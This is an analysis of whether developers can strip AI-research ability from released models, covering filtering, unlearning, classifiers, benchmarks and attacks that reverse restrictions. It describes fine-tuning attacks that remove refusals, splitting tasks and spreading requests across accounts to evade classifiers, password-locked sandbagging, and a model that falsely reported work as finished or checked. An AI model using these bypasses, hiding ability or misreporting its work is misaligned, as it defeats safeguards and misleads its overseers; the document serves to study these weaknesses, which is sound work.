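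AI research may divide in a similar way. Working out why a training program is slow resembles ordinary debugging, so a model would probably still learn to do it if AI research were left out of its training tasks. Direct practice may make much more difference to how well a model runs a long series of experiments, deciding after each result what to try next. A developer could leave that practice out of its public models' training. This would be far easier than unlearning, but Anthropic would give up a selling point, since it advertises Fable 5.2 for running machine learning experiments in a loop.

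### Why a research skill is harder to remove than facts

Relatively few documents contain facts such as which mutation makes a virus spread through the air, and a model that has not read those documents can't easily deduce the facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why their filtering worked much better than other teams' attempts to remove tendencies such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. AI research ability includes some knowledge that few documents contain, but much of it consists of using general knowledge well.

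A model can rebuild a missing skill from the skills it still has. Lee and colleagues' small model lost multiplication but could still add. A person in that position would work out 6 × 7 by adding six sevens. The model did not manage this, but today's models can reason through many steps before answering.

The same thing could happen with a standard technique in AI research called gradient accumulation. Suppose an engineer wants to update a model after every 64 examples, but the chip has room for only 16. The program can process four groups of 16, calculate the adjustment that each group calls for, and average them:

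g = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4

The result is the same as if the chip had processed all 64 together, provided the loss is a simple average over the examples. A model that had never read about this technique could derive it from school calculus and the fact that the chip is short of memory. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove the model's knowledge of calculus or its ability to reason about memory, which would make it of little use to any engineer.

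Filters also select text by subject, which is only a rough guide to what the text teaches. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier removes text about medicine, though ideally it would remove whatever improves medical ability. The difference could be large for AI research, because texts from fields that share its methods might make a model better at training other models even if those texts never mention AI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two questions as unresolved: how well filtering limits abilities that are intertwined with useful ones, and whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data.

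### Parts that might be separable

The best candidates for removal are pieces of knowledge that a model can't work out by reasoning. Most of a frontier lab's unpublished know-how is of this kind, including the proportions of code and web text that worked best, the settings that made a large training run fail after three weeks, and the ideas that looked good in small models but not in big ones. A model can reason about what to try, but finding the answers takes experiments, the largest of which are very expensive.

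A company can easily keep this know-how out of a public model by never training the model on its internal documents and code. If it wants its own staff to have a model that knows this material, it could put that knowledge in a removable module. Roland and colleagues chose Lisp partly to stand in for a proprietary codebase. Lisp is a favourable test because it looks unlike most programming languages, while a lab's training code probably uses the same language and libraries as everyone else's.

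This would prevent a public model from leaking the company's secrets, which Anthropic said was one way it might speed up other developers. It would do much less to stop a rival's engineers from getting ordinary help with their own code.

Recently published methods are also fairly easy to isolate, because they have names and dates. A developer could filter out every document that mentions the optimiser Muon, for example, and the model would presumably recommend an older one. But the user can attach the paper, and a competent lab's researchers would have read it anyway. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the missing information, and a model with web search could find the passage itself.

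Programming for unusual chips lies somewhere in between. The manuals and sample programs contain distinctive names, so a filter could find them, and general programming experience doesn't reveal how a particular chip behaves. A lab that owns the chips also has the manual, but a model reading it for the first time may write slower code than one that has seen thousands of examples. The first model could make up some of the difference by trial and error, since a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how long it takes.

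## Measuring whether the ability is gone

A developer that has restricted a model, whether in its weights or on the server, has to test whether the restriction works. The restricted model should do clearly worse on AI research tasks than the same model without the restriction, and about equally well on related tasks such as ordinary programming. The second comparison is needed because a model that has become worse at everything will also fail an AI research test. The loss also has to persist under elicitation, which means trying hard to get the best out of the model, for example by rewriting the prompt, supplying better tools, allowing more time or more attempts, or fine-tuning the model on examples of the task.

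Properly measuring whether the ability is gone requires comparing versions of the model with and without the safeguards. Anthropic can do this because it can run Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, with the safeguards off. Most outsiders can compare Fable 5 only with different models.

### Suppression and recovery

Two fractions are useful for summarising such a test. Suppression is the share of the model's advantage that the restriction takes away:

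suppression = (b − w) / (b − r)

Here b is the unrestricted model's score, w is the restricted model's score, and r is the score of the best alternative open to users. Suppose b = 60, w = 35 and r = 30. The unrestricted model scores 30 points more than the alternative, and the restriction removes 25 of those points, so suppression is 25/30, or 83%. At 0% the restriction has no effect on the score, and at 100% the restricted model scores no better than the alternative.

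Recovery is the share of the loss that someone manages to reverse. If a is the score after the attempt, then

recovery = (a − w) / (b − w)

With a = 55, recovery is 20/25, or 80%. The remaining suppression is the original 83% times the 20% that was not recovered, or about 17%.

Suppression also depends on r, which the developer doesn't control. If a rival releases a model that scores 45, the unrestricted model's advantage shrinks from 30 points to 15. The formula then gives 167%, because the restricted model scores lower than the rival's. Users would switch to the rival, so the restriction would deny them only 15 points. A developer should therefore publish all three scores and the percentage. When b and r are nearly equal, the percentage means very little.

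### Benchmarks of AI research

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published RE-Bench in November 2024. Its seven tasks include writing a fast kernel, speeding up a fine-tuning script, and using small training runs to predict good settings for a larger one. METR scaled the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and METR's own strong solution gets 1. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time and were slightly ahead at eight hours.

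OpenAI's MLE-bench (October 2024) uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent's score is the share of contests in which it would have won a medal, and the best agent at launch scored 16.9%. OpenAI's PaperBench (April 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers by writing the code from scratch. Another model grades the work against rubrics with 8,316 items in total. The best agent at launch scored 21%. Researchers who had doctorates or were studying for them scored 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours.

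Models have improved so much since then that these launch scores mostly show how hard the tasks once were. The contests and papers have also been public for years, so a newer model may have been trained on solutions to them. A restricted model could then score well from memory and appear better at research than it is.

A bigger problem for testing Anthropic's restriction is that none of these benchmarks involves training across thousands of chips, which is the kind of work the restriction targets. If the classifier is as narrow as Anthropic says, it should rarely flag work on a Kaggle contest. For this restriction, MLE-bench is therefore best treated as one of the neighbouring tasks, and a restricted model that did badly on it would be evidence that the restriction was too broad.

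Anthropic's own test, in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model, is closer to the target but still tiny. In June 2026 Anthropic found that the results depended partly on which type of processor happened to be available. It repeated the test on a single type, with about 30 attempts per model. The average speed-up rose from 42 to 61 times for Mythos Preview and from 35 to 51 times for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 reached 70 times. The change of hardware moved some scores by more than 40%, so a restricted and an unrestricted model could differ by that much just because they were tested on different machines.

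For speed-ups, it is more natural to use logarithms in the suppression formula. Suppose the unrestricted model makes the code 80 times faster, the restricted one 40 times and the alternative 20 times. Subtracting the raw speed-ups gives 40/60, or 67% suppression. Using logarithms gives 50%, because the drops from 80 to 40 and from 40 to 20 are both halvings.

FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, has much longer tasks. Its second version contains 34 engineering and research problems, such as translating a large physics program into another programming language or fine-tuning a language model to play a puzzle game. The strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours on each. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over five attempts. Anthropic reports 0.57 for Fable 5.1, 0.52 for Opus 5, 0.48 for Fable 5 and 0.32 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so even the best of these scores is well below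 the maximum. Because the average combines AI research with other engineering, a restriction that affected only a few tasks could easily go unnoticed, and scores for individual tasks would be more informative.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether a model can choose good experiments. It uses eight new AI research tasks, including selecting pretraining data, pretraining language models and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. The score measures how efficiently the model uses computing power compared with human experts. Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and budgets. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, equivalent to making the same progress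 with about 43% of the computing power. The models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

The restriction also covers Opus 5.5, so if Jaffe and Sherburn used the ordinary public version, a restricted model beat the best human attempts at planning AI research, on tasks that included pretraining. The classifier may not have flagged the requests because the experiments were small. That would fit Anthropic's narrow definition, but it would also mean outsiders can still get excellent help deciding what to try.

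### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. This has happened to the AI research tasks that Anthropic relied on to rule out dangerous ability. Mythos 5 passed the top human thresholds on all but one of them. The exception was writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it solved 85.3% of the complex tests and the threshold was 90%. Anthropic did not run the tasks on Mythos 5.1. In August the company said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, its stronger internal system, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", Axios reported.

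Saturated tests can still measure a restriction. If the unrestricted model always completes a task and the restricted model often fails it, the test will show a large loss. The test becomes useless only when the best alternative also completes the task every time, because b − r is then zero. Some of Anthropic's tasks also have no maximum score. On a kernel-writing task where a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of human work, Anthropic recorded speed-ups of 431-fold for Mythos 5 and 372-fold for Opus 4.7. Both exceed the threshold, but a restriction could still close the gap between them.

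### What short tests miss

Most benchmarks give a model quick, clear feedback, while researchers often wait days for a result that is expensive and hard to interpret. In a preliminary assessment that Anthropic published, METR found that Mythos 5.1 was particularly impressive at a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, where progress is easy to measure. The model was below expert level on an open-ended research report and on judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that much of AI research depends more on foresight and on researchers creating their own ways to check their work.

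A short test may also miss careless checking. A benchmark's automatic grader catches a false claim of success at once, but a research team may build on one for a week. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 by its own staff. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case it was monitoring the release of a software change and called the release healthy after checking for only one kind of error. It later underestimated the number of errors by a factor of about 20.

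Small losses can also add up over a long project. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each of which must succeed, and the restriction lowers the model's success rate per step from 99% to 97%. That two-percentage-point loss is easy to miss on a test of single steps, but it lowers the chance of completing the project from 37% to 5%. Researchers notice and correct many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller with good supervision.

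Judgment is harder to measure than coding. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Humans agreed on an estimated 77% of the 92 pairs. Fable 5 scored 60%, and guessing would score 50%. With so few pairs, the standard error of a score is about five points, so the test probably wouldn't detect a restriction that halved Fable 5's advantage over guessing.

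When tests are inconclusive, a developer can survey its staff. Anthropic did this in February, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the overall risk was very low but considers the survey weak evidence for that conclusion. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Five employees initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. METR also doubts that people can judge the most that elicitation could achieve with a model they have hardly used. A survey about a restriction would be even harder, since most users have never tried the unrestricted version.

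### Reading a restricted model's scores

Anthropic has published several scores for both a restricted model and the same weights without safeguards. In the table, r is the score of the Opus model Anthropic tested alongside them, and suppression is calculated from the other three columns.

| Test | Unrestricted (b) | Restricted (w) | Opus model (r) | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Mythos 5: 80.3% | Fable 5: 80.0% | Opus 4.8: 69.2% | 3% |
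| SWE-bench Verified | Mythos 5: 95.5% | Fable 5: 95.0% | Opus 4.8: 88.6% | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mythos 5: 88.0% | Fable 5: 84.3% | Opus 4.8: 82.7% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | Opus 5: 52.3% | 59% |

All four benchmarks test programming and other technical work, so ideally suppression would be close to zero. It is close to zero on the two SWE-bench tests, in which a model fixes problems in existing software. But on Terminal-Bench, users appear to lose more than half of what the better model offers. In the older version, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. The newer version includes tasks in computational biology and in making programs run faster on GPUs, both close to subjects that Anthropic restricts.

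The Terminal-Bench percentages are very uncertain. Anthropic gave each model 445 attempts at the older version. If each attempt is an independent pass or fail, the 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has a standard error of about 2.3 points and could be due to chance. Dividing it by another small gap adds more uncertainty, so the resulting 70% has a standard error of about 40 percentage points. The percentage for the newer version, which had more attempts and larger gaps, has a standard error of about 25 points.

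The suppression figure also depends on which model is used as the alternative. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on the older version when running in OpenAI's own coding program, slightly better than Opus 4.8, and using its score raises suppression to 80%. In another program, with the same settings, GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the benchmark's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did. That difference is more than half the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

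No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a restriction on AI research. Anthropic came closest with cybersecurity. Its classifiers triggered consistently on all its tests of cyber ability, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was no more useful than Opus 4.8 for such tasks and did not report separate scores. That implies suppression of about 100%. For AI research, Anthropic published scores for Mythos 5 but none for Fable 5 on the restricted work. Anthropic predicted in the original card, as quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, "minimal behavioral impact on the model" apart from making it less effective at developing frontier models. The prediction does not specify how much less effective.

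METR's results on the small-model training contest are poor evidence that a restriction held Fable 5 back. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Fable 5, but it is also a newer model, and METR thinks Anthropic may have trained it on similar tasks. Opus 5 was also well behind Mythos 5.1, even though it has no AI research restriction.

Even a perfect classifier may be withholding very little at the moment, because the fallback models are so good. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5 scored 45% without safeguards and Opus 5 scored 52%, so someone whose request to Fable 5 falls back to Opus 5 may get a better answer to this kind of problem. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model receives the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Opus 5 did slightly better on it than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that Mythos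 5.1 scored lower because it ran shorter investigations. The company's staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat but not dramatically more useful in practice, so b − r is probably small for much of this work.

### Refusal, weak elicitation or real loss

A model can get a low score because it refused tasks, because the tester didn't bring out its ability, or because it lacks the ability. Refusals are usually the easiest to identify. Anthropic's API labels blocked requests with a category, and testers can read the transcripts to find refusals by the model itself. They can then score the remaining tasks separately. Suppose a restricted model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 36 of the other 60. Its overall score is 36%, but it solved 60% of the tasks it attempted. If the unrestricted model also solves 36 of those same 60 tasks, the restriction hasn't lowered the model's score on the tasks it attempts.

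Whether refusals should count as suppression depends on how the developer releases the model. When the developer hosts the model, a refusal denies the customer help even if the model was capable of giving it. With an open-weight model, users may be able to remove the refusals, so the score on the tasks the model attempts is a better guide.

A model may also hold back without openly refusing. In Anthropic's biology tests, a version of Mythos 5 trained not to refuse still sometimes considered refusing or underperforming. Testers can look for this in the model's written reasoning, though a model doesn't always write down why it held back.

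Weak elicitation is harder to rule out. When Anthropic repeated its language model training test, Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speed-up, compared with 51-fold for the older Opus 4.7, even though nobody had tried to remove the skill. In the transcripts, Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements because it judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to the best of Opus 4.7, so Anthropic concluded that the model had the ability but used it less consistently. Telling it to keep going might have closed much of the gap.

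A model's average success rate can understate what a user can get from it, which is a reason to report its best attempts as well. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of solving the problem at least once. A user who can check the answers automatically, as when writing a fast kernel, can keep the one that works. A restriction that cuts the success rate from 50% to 10% looks severe on an ordinary benchmark, but this user mainly needs some extra computing to make up for it.

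Trying harder to elicit an ability can change how two models compare. Anthropic tests whether its models can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5 initially did worse at this than Mythos Preview. After Anthropic optimised the prompts automatically or fine-tuned the model on successful examples, Mythos 5 came close to the score that Mythos Preview had achieved without this help. Testers should put the same effort into the restricted and unrestricted versions of a model, so that they don't mistake a difference in effort for a difference in ability.

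Sometimes a score falls because of the grading. On FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to existing software, Fable 5.1 scored lower when it was allowed to work harder. Anthropic found that its solutions were correct more often, but it also made small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file, and the grader counted these as failures. A tester who saw only the final score might have concluded that the model had become worse at programming.

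Any shortfall that remains after all these checks may be a real loss of ability, though testers can never be certain that they have tried the right prompt or tool. Fine-tuning is the most demanding check, but it can teach the model something new. Suppose the restricted model from the earlier example rises from 35 to 55 after fine-tuning on AI research tasks. The recovery formula gives 80%, which could mean that most of the hidden ability returned. But if a similar model that never had the ability also reaches 55 after the same training, the restricted model probably learned the skill from the fine-tuning. If the other model reaches only 38, most of the ability was probably still there. Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested how fast their bilingual model relearned Korean.

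## Recovering the ability through fine-tuning and other routes

Premise 5, that the suppression survives attempts to undo it, may hold for models served by their developer but fail for open-weight models, which anyone can alter in private.

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to restore AI research ability as a whole. The closest experiment concerns coding, and most of the others concern biology, medicine or refusals of harmful requests.

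### Refusals in open-weight models

Refusal training is the easiest restriction to undo. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They gave the models' answers to harmful requests a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74, including the five models with extra training meant to protect their refusals.

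The 90% condition excludes attacks that remove the refusals but ruin the model. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) produced a model damaged in this way, which scored over 93% for harmfulness but had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers. Even a 10% loss could be a nuisance in AI research, because small losses add up over a long project.

Inventors of tamper-resistant training often report much better results than other people can reproduce. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers on these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (a step is one update of the weights). When outside teams attacked the defences, the best lasted several hundred steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes TAR and SEAM, two methods designed to resist fine-tuning,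 as still brittle.

Users no longer need to remove refusals themselves. Around the start of September 2026, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration launched a commercial version of GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed. The Chinese lab Z.ai had released the original open-weight model only the month before. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Abliteration says that the model's reasoning, coding and agentic strength are unchanged. This claim comes from the seller, but it is consistent with what Hossain and colleagues found in smaller models. The company advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity and similar work. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse AI research, the same treatment would probably have removed that refusal too.

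### Hidden, unlearned and filtered abilities

A developer can also train a model to do a task badly instead of refusing it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, to write subtly faulty code whenever a task contained a certain trigger. They chose the programming tasks to represent AI research. With the trigger, the model's score fell from about 65% to about 20%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, failed to restore the score when the suppression was strong. Fine-tuning on examples from a smaller model restored it completely within about 100 steps. The team had expected this because it had created the weakness by narrow fine-tuning.

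In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues hid models' abilities behind a password, and reinforcement learning was largely enough to bring them back. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovering, without fine-tuning, 90–101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Its method also worked on code generation.

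Fine-tuning isn't always the best way to recover a suppressed ability. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning raised two password-locked Mistral models to between 18% and 39% accuracy, while showing them five examples raised them to 51% and 58%. On a Mistral model suppressed by a different method, fine-tuning reached 58% and the five examples only 27%. If one method fails to reverse the suppression, the developer still can't call it durable, because someone with the weights can try the other methods too and keep the best result.

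Unlearning lasts longer than refusals in some tests, but usually not by much. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text a small model needed to match one that had never lost the subject. After RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject, the model needed only 13 million tokens. It needed 92 million when they had left the biology articles out of its training, or had confined biology to part of its weights and deleted that part.

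*DETER* compares several methods for withholding medical knowledge, in models with about a billion weights. Its own method filters medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, also trains the model to predict some of those documents badly. Restoring the medical knowledge then took about 20 times as much training as it did after filtering alone. This ratio grew with model size, and was only about 3 in a model with 113 million weights.

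| Suppression | Study | Ability and model size | Cost of the attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, including five models with added tamper resistance | Hossain and colleagues | Harmful requests, up to 8 billion weights | 40 trials per attack on each model | Harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1 in all 21 models |
| Training to write faulty code | Jang and colleagues | Coding, 14 billion | About 80–100 steps | Full recovery, from about 20% to 65% |
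| Unlearning (RMU) | Shilov and colleagues | Biology, 254 million | 13 million tokens | Full recovery |
| Strict filtering, or deleting a reserved part | Shilov and colleagues | Biology, 254 million | 92 million tokens | Full recovery |
| Document filtering | *DETER* | Medicine, 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Full recovery |
| Document filtering, then RMU | *DETER* | Medicine, 1 billion | 0.15 million tokens | Full recovery |
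| Token filtering | *DETER* | Medicine, 1 billion | 0.23 million tokens | Full recovery |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | *DETER* | Medicine, 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Full recovery |
| Document filtering | O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-related biology, 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance throughout |

Shilov and colleagues, like *DETER*, use "full recovery" to mean that the model predicted text on the subject as well as an unfiltered model did. The model may still have been worse at using the knowledge.

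The amounts of fine-tuning text needed to recover an ability are not comparable across studies. In *DETER*, a filtered model matched an unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 3,000 times as much text. The unfiltered model in *DETER* was easier to match because it had learned medicine mostly from educational web pages, while the test used research articles. A model could close much of the gap just by getting used to how research articles are written. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still behind the filtered one after the longest attacks.

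Even comparisons of the same two methods can give different results. Rathi and Radford found token filtering about ten times as robust as unlearning, while the *DETER* figures for the two methods differ by a factor of only 1.5. The gap is probably smaller because *DETER* applied unlearning to a model that had already gone through filtering, so its unlearning figure measures the two methods combined.

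### The cost in computing

The estimate C = 6ND also applies to fine-tuning. The number of weights N is the same in pretraining and fine-tuning, so the ratio of computing used equals the ratio of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on 550 billion tokens and attacked with 305 million, so their attack used about 0.06% as much computing as pretraining. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. At the same speed, restoring the most resistant model in *DETER* would take one chip about two minutes.

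If cost rose in proportion to model size, an attack with 305 million tokens on a model with a trillion weights would cost roughly $20,000. The actual cost could be lower, since many large models use only some of their weights for each token, or higher, since large models are harder to run. A larger model might also need more or less text. But a lab that trains frontier models could afford the attack even if it cost a hundred times as much.

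The training examples may cost more than the computing. An attacker can download millions of medical articles, but nobody publishes complete records of how a frontier lab planned, ran and debugged its experiments. A shortage of examples hardly limited Jang and colleagues in coding, because a smaller model could supply them. Examples of long research projects would be harder to find, although a lab has its own.

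### Evidence that suppression can last

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the best result for unlearning, using a new method called JensUn. The paper used JensUn to remove facts on five topics from a model, then fine-tuned the model on other material. Afterward, the model answered 3% of questions about the removed facts correctly, compared with 23% when RMU was used for the unlearning. In a harder test, fine-tuning directly retaught two of the topics, and accuracy on the other three rose to 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

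These tests measure whether forgotten facts come back when the attacker trains on something else. A lab trying to restore AI research ability would train on AI research, so the results are more relevant to accidental recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for customer service could therefore restore the ability without meaning to.

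When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, those trained on filtered data learned no more about weapons. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on a forbidden subject, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. However, it did prevent models from using forbidden information supplied in the prompt, which filtering did not. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt containing the answer.

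### Why fine-tuning so often works

Refusal training and most unlearning only hide an ability, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model to use it again. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, a larger model fine-tuned on examples from a model with 4 billion weights returned to its own former level, so it was presumably recovering its old skill rather than learning the smaller model's.

In *DETER*, the medical errors of the model that had gone through RMU fell steeply at the start of fine-tuning, while those of the model suppressed throughout pretraining fell gradually. This difference also suggests that the knowledge was still accessible after RMU. Rathi and Radford argue that a model isn't organised in a way that lets anyone remove a single ability after pretraining.

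If the model never learned the ability, the attacker has to teach it from the beginning, which takes longer. But the developer gets this protection only for material it can leave out. *DETER* shows how hard it is to remove one subject without harming a related one, even with medicine and biology. Its method increased the model's error by 4.09 on medical questions and by 0.59 on biology questions, about a seventh as much. AI research overlaps with ordinary programming at least as much as medicine does with biology, so customers might notice that the model has become worse at programming.

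### Targets who know how to fine-tune

Users' ignorance of machine learning helps protect most restrictions on dangerous knowledge. Someone who downloads a restricted model to build a biological weapon has to learn how to fine-tune it, or find help, before it is useful. A lab that wants help with AI research already employs people who fine-tune models for a living, and it has the chips, the evaluation tools and a supply of good examples in its own code. For an open-weight model, AI research is therefore probably the hardest ability to withhold from the people the restriction is meant to stop.

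The same restriction would work better on everyone else. A student or a small travel firm might not know how to remove it or want to risk breaking the model. So a developer could end up withholding the ability mainly from users it had no reason to fear. Even this effect would be temporary if companies such as Abliteration sold unrestricted versions.

A lab skilled enough to restore the ability can still benefit from it, because fine-tuning an existing model is much easier than frontier research. Many university groups can fine-tune a model, but few of them could build a pretraining system for 10,000 chips. Even a lab whose engineers could do the work themselves can benefit from a model that does in an hour what would take them a week.

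Fine-tuning won't give a rival the unpublished results that a developer kept out of the training data, because the model never learned them.

On a served model, skill at fine-tuning gives the lab much less of an advantage, because it can't reach the weights.

### Fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model and serves the result.

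In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested fine-tuning services for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. After fine-tuning, they rarely refused and all scored over 80%. FAR.AI's full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), followed in July and added newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It reports that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service screened customers' training data for harmful material and that Google's Vertex AI did not, but it still calls resistance to fine-tuning an unsolved problem. All these models are now old, and the companies may have improved their screening since.

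A developer that offers fine-tuning has every training example, can test the finished model before the customer gets it, and can keep checking the model's answers. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks, though not more sophisticated ones. Screening is harder for AI research, because examples that restore the ability could look like any company's code. But if the restriction is a separate classifier, as with Fable 5, fine-tuning the model doesn't remove it. A developer can also decline to offer fine-tuning for its strongest models.

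### Bypassed classifiers and divided work

In tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, outside experts got some forbidden help within hours or days but could not reliably get it throughout long tasks. Anthropic has published no such tests of the AI research classifier. Each blocked request leaves a record, so the developer can detect many failed attempts, but it may not notice a successful one until it reviews the traffic later.

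A user can also divide a forbidden project into parts that look harmless. Anthropic tested this by having a Claude model break short cybersecurity tasks into smaller pieces. This automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, which had weaker safeguards. So a good classifier can recognise some projects from their parts.

The result would probably be worse for AI research, because a piece of a cyberattack often still looks like part of an attack, while a piece of a training system may be an ordinary networking program. But dividing the work also makes the help less useful. The lab's own engineers have to design the system, decide what to ask for and fit the answers together, so the model helps them program faster but doesn't help them direct the research.

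The developer is most likely to notice a rival by looking at an account's whole history. Suppose a rival sends 200 requests, each with a 1% chance of triggering the classifier, and an innocent customer sends 200 with a 0.02% chance each. If the chances are independent, the rival has an 87% chance of at least one flag and the innocent customer has a 4% chance. With 1,000 innocent customers for every rival, about 39 innocent customers would be flagged, so one flag is weak evidence that an account belongs to a rival. If the developer investigates only accounts with two or more flags, it has a 60% chance of catching the rival and would investigate, on average, fewer than one of the 1,000 innocent customers.

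This works only if the rival uses one account. If it spreads the same 200 requests evenly over 100 accounts, the chance that any account gets two flags falls to about 1%.

### False identities

Chinese labs have already run campaigns that used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic figures reported by Lawfare. That is about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. In April 2026, a White House memo accused mostly China-based groups of hiding behind proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

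The NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory describes a grey market of resellers that hide where requests come from, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams. Most of it concerns distillation, but the agencies also write that the Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development, including generating, analysing and refining code. Anthropic's restriction is meant to prevent exactly this use.

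Developers can look for accounts that use far more than their subscription suggests, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and personal accounts with the traffic of a large company. The agencies also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread over several of them may look small to each. In April, the government proposed sharing information and developing best practices, but Lawfare was unimpressed. These signs are better at revealing heavy use than careful use, so they could miss a ten-person team that wants help with its training code and doesn't need millions of exchanges.

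### Distillation

A lab that distils Fable 5 may not need to ask it about AI research to recover some of the withheld ability. When a classifier withholds the ability, the full model still answers other programming questions, and its answers can teach a copy to program and reason well, which would give the copy many of the skills that AI research requires. The copy would probably be weaker at the restricted work because it would have fewer examples of it, but nobody has measured how much weaker.

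According to the September advisory, six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies that issued it say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with a classifier against distillation, so if the agencies are right, Moonshot got around the classifier within three months. The agencies also list software engineering and reinforcement learning, both useful for AI research, among the abilities Moonshot targeted in American models.

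The advisory is less reliable on details. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models or may have mixed up the dates. The advisory also doesn't estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without the copied data.

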